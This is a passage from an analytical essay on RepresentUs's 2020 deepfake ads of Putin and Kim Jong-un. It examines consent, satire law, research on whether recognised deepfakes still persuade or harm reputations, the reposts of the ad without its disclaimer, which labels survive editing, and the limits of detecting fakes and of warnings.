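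The National Intelligence Council's assessment came out six months after the ads, but the makers could already have known that Russia was interfering. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, had told a House committee on 17 September that Russia was very actively trying to damage Biden's campaign. Leaving this out of the ads mattered, because the council judged that greater public awareness of influence operations had probably helped to counter them. RepresentUs was entitled to argue that closed polling places were the bigger danger, but one more line admitting that Russia was meddling anyway would have made the argument more accurate, though it would have weakened the joke.

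### Consent

Putin and Kim did not agree to appear in the ads, and nothing in the makers' accounts suggests anyone asked them. A disclaimer does not make up for this lack of consent, because it protects the audience and not the person whose face is used. When *shots* asked about the legal side of using someone's likeness, Math pretended he had nothing to do with the campaign and asked whether the conversation was off the record.

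RepresentUs did obtain consent the next time it used deepfakes, in "Don't Let AI Steal Your Vote", released in October 2024. In the video, the actor Rosario Dawson and other celebrities warn of fake messages saying that a polling place has moved, that voting has been extended or that voters need new documents. The ending reveals that some of the stars are deepfakes laid over other actors, as De Luce (2024) reported in *Can you spot the celebrity 'deepfakes' in a new ad*. Dawson appeared in person, but Chris Rock, Amy Schumer and Michael Douglas were deepfakes, according to KPAX, which put the video's views at more than 6 million. Lynn said that everyone shown had either performed in person or "gave us their likeness". Schumer and Douglas had shared "Dictators" four years earlier.

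The later ad also fits Silver's earlier argument better, because it is about deception by AI and the surprise at the end demonstrates that deception. It kept the late reveal that critics had disliked in 2020, but a viewer who misses the ending still gets sound advice from a celebrity who agreed to give it. The tone had also changed. Lynn told De Luce that the group wanted to get people thinking without "freak[ing] people out", nearly the opposite of the plan for "Dictators".

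Consent is more complicated when the person depicted is dead. Javier Valdez, a Mexican journalist who reported on organised crime, was murdered in Culiacán in 2017. In October 2020 the agency Publicis Mexico and the press-freedom group Propuesta Cívica released a deepfake in which he tells the Mexican president that he is not afraid, "because they can't kill me twice". According to D&AD's *How one advertising agency spoke truth with a deepfake* (2021), the agency showed a rough version to Propuesta Cívica's director, who took it to Valdez's widow, the journalist Griselda Triana. She approved the project and wrote the first script. When she said the voice was wrong, the team recorded three actors from Valdez's region and blended their voices. The agency's Diego Wallach believes the video helped move the murder case forward, though this is his own account.

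Triana's permission is about as good a substitute for her husband's as anyone could get, and she had a say in the words as well as the use of his face.

Nobody would expect satirists to get this kind of approval from a ruler. If they needed it, rulers could block satire of themselves, and the worst rulers would do so most often. Wade told *shots* that he relied on a legal exception for caricature, parody and pastiche, but the passage he quoted concerns copyright, which protects films and photographs but not faces. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988) is more directly relevant. It protected a magazine's mock advertisement that contained an invented, obscene interview with the preacher Jerry Falwell. The Court held that public figures cannot collect damages for the distress such a parody causes unless it contains a false statement of fact made knowingly or recklessly.

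The magazine won partly because no reasonable reader would have taken the interview as fact. A cartoon or stage impression is also recognizable as an imitation. A good deepfake hides that it is one, so the argument that satire doesn't need the subject's consent gets weaker as the likeness improves. "Dictators" is therefore an awkward example of satire, since its makers wanted a convincing likeness and a serious tone.

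It also matters what an ad takes from the person it shows. Valdez's video and the 2024 ad draw on viewers' trust in and affection for the people shown, and using that without permission would be a kind of theft. Extinction Rebellion's video of Sophie Wilmès did use a prime minister's authority to support views she had not expressed. "Dictators" uses only the menace of Putin and Kim, without relying on viewers to trust them, and both men head authoritarian governments with ample means of replying. On balance, RepresentUs did not need to ask their permission, but it should have labeled the ad earlier for its viewers.

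### Can a fake persuade people who recognise it?

Later research suggests that such a label might not have ruined the effect, though the makers had reason to fear it would. In *Fighting fake news with fake faces*, published in the journal *Information, Communication & Society*, Hang Lu, a communication researcher at the University of Michigan, tested what he calls "deepfake self-debunking", in which a fake version of a person retracts that person's own false claims. He assigned each of 1,346 people to one of four videos of Trump. In three of them, a deepfake Trump retracted false statements about windmills and wind energy, either seriously, with harmless humour or with biting satire. The control group saw a real video of him talking about government spending and a funding freeze.

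Scherer reports in *Funny deepfake videos can reduce misinformation beliefs*, a summary for Harvard's school of public health, that all three deepfakes lowered false beliefs compared with the control, even though nearly 80% of participants recognised the video as fake. Among Trump's supporters, harmless humour worked better than satire. Lu traced the difference to counterarguing, or how much viewers mentally argued back.

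Lu's experiment offers only limited evidence about ads like "Dictators". Participants corrected a belief, but Lu found no difference in their support for policies, and RepresentUs wanted its viewers to act. Because the control video was about another subject, the experiment shows that a deepfake correction worked better than no correction, but not that it worked better than a plain fact-check read by an ordinary presenter, which would be cheaper and raise no question of consent. Lu's abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so it does not establish whether they are large enough to justify making a deepfake.

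If a recognised fake can correct a belief, it may also be able to damage someone's reputation. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which Michael Hameleers and colleagues showed more than 3,000 Americans and Dutch people either a real political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. The Dutch one gave a moderate Christian Democrat, Sybrand Buma, an extreme speech against immigrants. Viewers found both deepfakes much less believable than the real speeches, but still thought worse of the politicians. The damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters and had largely faded by the end of the week.

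Participants' wider political beliefs did not change in that experiment, whereas beliefs about wind energy did in Lu's. This may be because people give up a specific claim about windmills more easily than a view of the Capitol riot. For advocates, the result means that a disclaimer does not make a deepfake harmless to the person shown. Putin and Kim had few American supporters to lose, but a candidate shown in a deepfake a month before an election could lose votes.

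### Normalising the technique

The Next Web's writer also thought that "Dictators" gave a good excuse for a bad practice. Experts had feared that deepfakes would be used to influence politics, and now a nonpartisan group was doing so for a good cause. The argument is that if respectable campaigners make deepfakes of their opponents, less scrupulous ones will find it easier to do the same.

Political campaigns have since adopted AI-generated video. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, found 220 campaign videos that used AI for some or all of their content, with over $137 million spent on them up to 11 October 2026, compared with less than $50,000 for the 2024 campaigns. More than 70% of the 2026 videos carried no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). By the end of the midterms, the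 total had reached $187 million, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

These totals include much that nobody would call a deepfake, such as a generated handshake in place of stock footage. They also include attack ads such as one from Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes such ads as "warping the unspoken norms" of campaigning.

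The timing is evidence against blaming RepresentUs. If "Dictators" had broken a taboo, some of the growth in spending on AI video should have appeared by 2024, but American campaigns were still spending almost nothing on it that year. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, offered Rogelberg other explanations. He said that campaigns adopt new technology slowly because they worry about ethics and their own voters' reactions, and that Republican voters had become more comfortable with AI as their leaders promoted it. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026) attribute the missing labels partly to a patchwork of state laws.

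Ridout's account leaves some room for the argument about norms, because it implies that campaigns once held back partly for ethical reasons. Every well-meant deepfake makes a flat rule against the technique a little harder to defend, because the campaigners who used it can no longer object to all deepfakes. They can object only to particular uses, as Talarico did when he complained that Paxton's campaign was "lying about a candidate in this race".

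## What happened when the disclaimer was cut off

In April 2023, two and a half years after the election, the Putin ad began circulating again without the closing text that identifies it as fake. On 16 April an Instagram user posted a split-screen video, captioned "truth", in which the fake Putin gives his speech while an unidentified man listens intently, under the words "Listen here!" Other users also shared the video, according to *The Putin 'democracy' video*, a fact-check from the European Broadcasting Union.

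Four fact-checking teams traced the clip to RepresentUs. They looked for other evidence that Putin had given such a speech, and none of them describes a forensic examination of the picture. Putterman, at PolitiFact, reasoned that a public address by Putin to Americans in English would be worldwide news, and found no reports of one. Lead Stories searched for similar clips. Sellers, in *Did Vladimir Putin Blame Americans For Interfering With Their Own Democracy?*, went through the speeches on Putin's website and the Kremlin's Twitter account. EBU compared the voice with a rare 2013 recording of Putin speaking English and noticed that the two differed. Its fact-checkers then searched Google for the quote and found an article about the 2020 deepfakes, which led them to the original video.

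The original was easy to find because RepresentUs had left it on YouTube under its own name and the press had written about it. Someone trying to hide a fake's origin would not leave this evidence.

Lynn, by then the group's chief executive, told Putterman, "As we make clear in our video, it's fake – and that's exactly the point." A spokesperson sent Sellers much the same statement. The video RepresentUs published did make this clear, but the Instagram version lacked the disclaimer. It also lacked the tags calling the footage a "deepfake", which were in the YouTube description. RepresentUs did not discuss the missing text in the replies the fact-checkers quoted.

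Nobody knows how many people saw the reposts or believed them. The only engagement figure in the fact-checks is Sellers's count of more than 700 likes on an Instagram post, which is modest for a clip that EBU called viral. There are no known reports of a further wave between 2024 and 2026, though small reposts could easily escape notice. The caption is also ambiguous, since a user who writes "truth" above the speech may think Putin gave it or may simply agree with it.

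Some people who shared the clip seem to have had a political motive. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, reported in *Volodymyr Putin criticizes the United States in a recorded video* that anonymous accounts with a pro-Russian line were circulating it. The watchdog thought they wanted to suggest that America was no better than Russia. The notice is undated and names no accounts, so it is unclear how large the effort was, whether it began before or after the Instagram post, or whether the Russian state was involved. But it lends some support to The Next Web's 2020 complaint that the ads gave the real dictators a helpful denial.

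### Which labels would have survived

The disclaimer came after the speech, so removing it left no visible gap. Anyone who trimmed the video to its most striking 25 seconds would have cut the disclaimer, even without meaning to mislead.

RepresentUs could have kept a label on screen throughout, as The Next Web's writer wanted, or had a narrator say that the video was fake. A platform can also add its own label to a post, and the file itself can carry provenance data, a record of who made it and how. These methods survive different kinds of editing and sharing.

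| Label | What it survives | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Text after the speech | Muting, copying the whole video | Trimming the end, leaving early |
| Text on screen throughout | Trimming, muting, leaving early, posting elsewhere | Cropping or covering the text |
| Spoken notice | Cropping, most split screens | Muting, replacing the sound, trimming out the notice |
| Platform label | Trimming or cropping before the upload, if the platform recognises the copy | Saving the video and posting it elsewhere |
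| Provenance data | Copying the original file intact | Recording the screen, uploading to a site that strips the data |

Text across the fake Putin's chest would probably have been the most effective disclaimer in April 2023. A split screen would have shrunk the text, but the user couldn't have cropped it out without cutting away much of Putin as well. A determined propagandist could still have blurred it, but the tampering would have been obvious.

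Platforms tend to label fakes late because somebody has to notice them first. Putterman reported that Meta flagged the Instagram post, but a flag on one post doesn't appear on copies on other companies' sites.

Provenance data is even easier to lose. Deepfakes typically reach social media without their metadata, according to *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021). Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The American Prospect, in *American politics inundated with AI deepfakes* (2026), that campaigns should instead use provenance data to mark their authentic videos, so that voters can recognise them. That might help a candidate whose supporters learn to expect the mark, but it would have done little against the fake Putin, because few Americans would know whether a real Kremlin video should carry one.

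Other fake videos have lost their labels in the same way. In 2023 a meme account posted a fake video of Florida governor Ron DeSantis dropping out of the presidential race, and labelled it a deepfake. PolitiFact (2023) reported that copies without the label gained thousands of views on Twitter and TikTok. Full Fact's *Video of Vladimir Putin criticising UK's 'hypocrisy' on Gaza isn't real* traced another fake Putin clip to a TikTok post whose disclaimer called it a "fictional dramatization".

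### Could viewers spot the fake unaided?

Soon after the ads came out, Groh and his colleagues tested whether people could spot fake videos of the same two leaders, and they published the results in the journal *PNAS* in 2022. In one experiment, 304 Americans recruited for the study and 9,188 visitors to a website watched ten-second clips and moved a slider to show how confident they were that each was real or fake. Fifty of the clips showed unknown actors, and the others included one real and one fake video each of Kim and Putin.

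Groh and colleagues compared these people with the leading detection model, which had beaten 2,115 others in a contest with $1 million in prize money. The model correctly classified 80% of the clips of unknown actors, while the recruited participants were right in 66% of their attempts. But the model gave the fake Kim only a 2% chance of being a deepfake and the fake Putin 8%, and 60% of the recruited participants outperformed it on the videos of the leaders.

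On their own, participants did better than the model, which was confidently wrong. They correctly identified the fake Kim 56% of the time, little better than chance, and the fake Putin 70% of the time. When they then saw the model's scores and could revise their answers, their accuracy fell to 34% for Kim and 55% for Putin.

These fakes may have been the RepresentUs ads, but this cannot be confirmed because the 2021 version of the paper and its supporting information do not name the source of the clips. The timing fits, and Groh and colleagues suggest that participants may have asked themselves whether Kim and Putin speak English. But they describe the clips as lip-sync fakes, whereas the ads were face swaps. They thought the model might have failed because it had learned from face swaps and not from lip-syncing. If the clips were the ads, that reasoning would not work, and the studio's clean-up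 of the visible flaws would be a more likely explanation.

People have an advantage over the model with a famous speaker because they can use what they know about him, while the model analyzed only the picture. They may know that Putin rarely speaks English in public, remember his voice, or doubt that he would say such a thing, much as the fact-checkers did in 2023. But participants were evidently studying the face as well, because their accuracy on the fake Putin clip dropped by about 21 percentage points when the researchers shifted the top half of his face out of line with the bottom half.

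They also knew to look for fakes, because the website told them that half the videos were deepfakes. People scrolling through Instagram don't get that warning, and most of them don't examine each video for signs of forgery.

Both deepfakes and detectors have changed since 2020. Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, tested detectors against newer kinds of fake and found that many performed markedly worse. Their 271 human participants also did poorly against the best fakes. The test somewhat favored the fakes, because the detectors dated from 2018 to 2023 and some of the generators were newer. The clips were also silent and only five seconds long, so viewers couldn't use the voice or the words, which give the fake Putin away.

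People's accuracy at spotting deepfakes varies widely with the material. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and gives a range of 58% to 89% for video. In one experiment it cites, people detected 71% of the easy deepfakes but only 25% of the very difficult ones. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which people were asked to pick the one deepfake out of five videos. Only 21.6% succeeded, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

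### Does a visible warning remove the influence?

People may still be influenced by a deepfake even if its label survives and they read it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, people watched a deepfake, made with the face-swap program DeepFaceLab, in which a fictional local official, John Carter, apparently admitted to taking a bribe. Some participants first read a warning that this video was a deepfake. In the second experiment, others read only that deepfakes exist. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession.

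Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). In the second experiment, the average was 2.14 for people who saw the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 for those who had read the specific warning and −0.29 for the control group. The specific warning removed more than half of the effect, but 47% of the people who read it still judged Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason, compared with 10% of the control group.

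Many people who believed the warning still relied on the video. Of the 52 people in the first experiment who read the specific warning and agreed that the video was fake, more than half still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. The third experiment used a different story, a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, and a newer method of generating video. Half of those who accepted the warning relied on the confession.

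The study's weak point is that participants judged a fictional man, Carter, from a fake video in an invented story. Some may have played along, as people accept that a character in a film is a murderer. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in participants' written explanations but could not rule it out.

A larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result in two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. In a deepfake video, a witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. Participants who had read a warning still rated him guiltier than people who had never seen the video. In the second experiment, some also heard a voiceover that described the witness as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the voiceover only halved the deepfake's effect.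 The researchers suggest that people keep believing an accusation when they have no other explanation of who committed the crime.

The warning Spearing and colleagues used filled the screen for at least five seconds. They point out that real-world labels are often subtle and may go unnoticed, so warnings may have less effect in practice. But they think a warning might work better when the fake contradicts what people know about a famous person, as an English-speaking Putin does.

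Evidence is mixed on fact-checks, which come after the video. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) tested fake scandal videos on 2,085 people and found that journalists' fact-checks could reduce the damage to politicians' reputations. In the experiment with fake speeches by Pelosi and Buma, fact-checks made people less likely to believe the footage but did not repair the politicians' reputations, according to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*.

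RepresentUs wanted viewers of "Dictators" to know that Putin was fake and still worry about closed polling places, so lingering influence would have been partly welcome. With the reposts, the concern is that a viewer who later learned the clip was fake might keep some of the impression it had left.

### Doubt about real videos

General warnings have a different drawback. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that telling people about deepfakes made them suspect real videos and did not help them spot fake ones. They ran both experiments in 2020, the year of the ads.

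The first study had 1,396 participants and used an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Participants saw either the real recording or a deepfake of it, and half of them saw a warning above the video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. On a seven-point scale, the warning raised belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real recording.

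For the second experiment, Ternovski and colleagues chose a genuine clip that sounds false, in which the Republican Mitt Romney promised in a 2002 debate to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The 1,925 participants all knew that Romney was a Republican. A warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also made people 14 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion, so it left some of them with a false belief about him.

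The warning appeared directly above the video, but in ordinary life days or weeks may pass between seeing a news story about deepfakes and watching a politician's speech. Ternovski and colleagues also caution that they tested only alarming messages, and that practical training might not have the same effect.

Clark and Lewandowsky found a related problem with general warnings. Their warning did not significantly change whether people thought a video was fake, but it lowered the guilt rating for Carter's real confession from 2.18 to 1.49. They recommend avoiding general warnings. The closing line of "Dictators" was a safer, specific warning about its own footage, though Silver's wider aim of exposing the threat of deepfakes is closer to a general warning.

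A specific label also does harm if it is wrong. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that the real recording of Carter was a deepfake, many believed them. Ternovski and colleagues describe a case in which Pennsylvania police accused a woman of faking a video of teenage cheerleaders vaping, but forensic experts later found no evidence of manipulation. The officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye".
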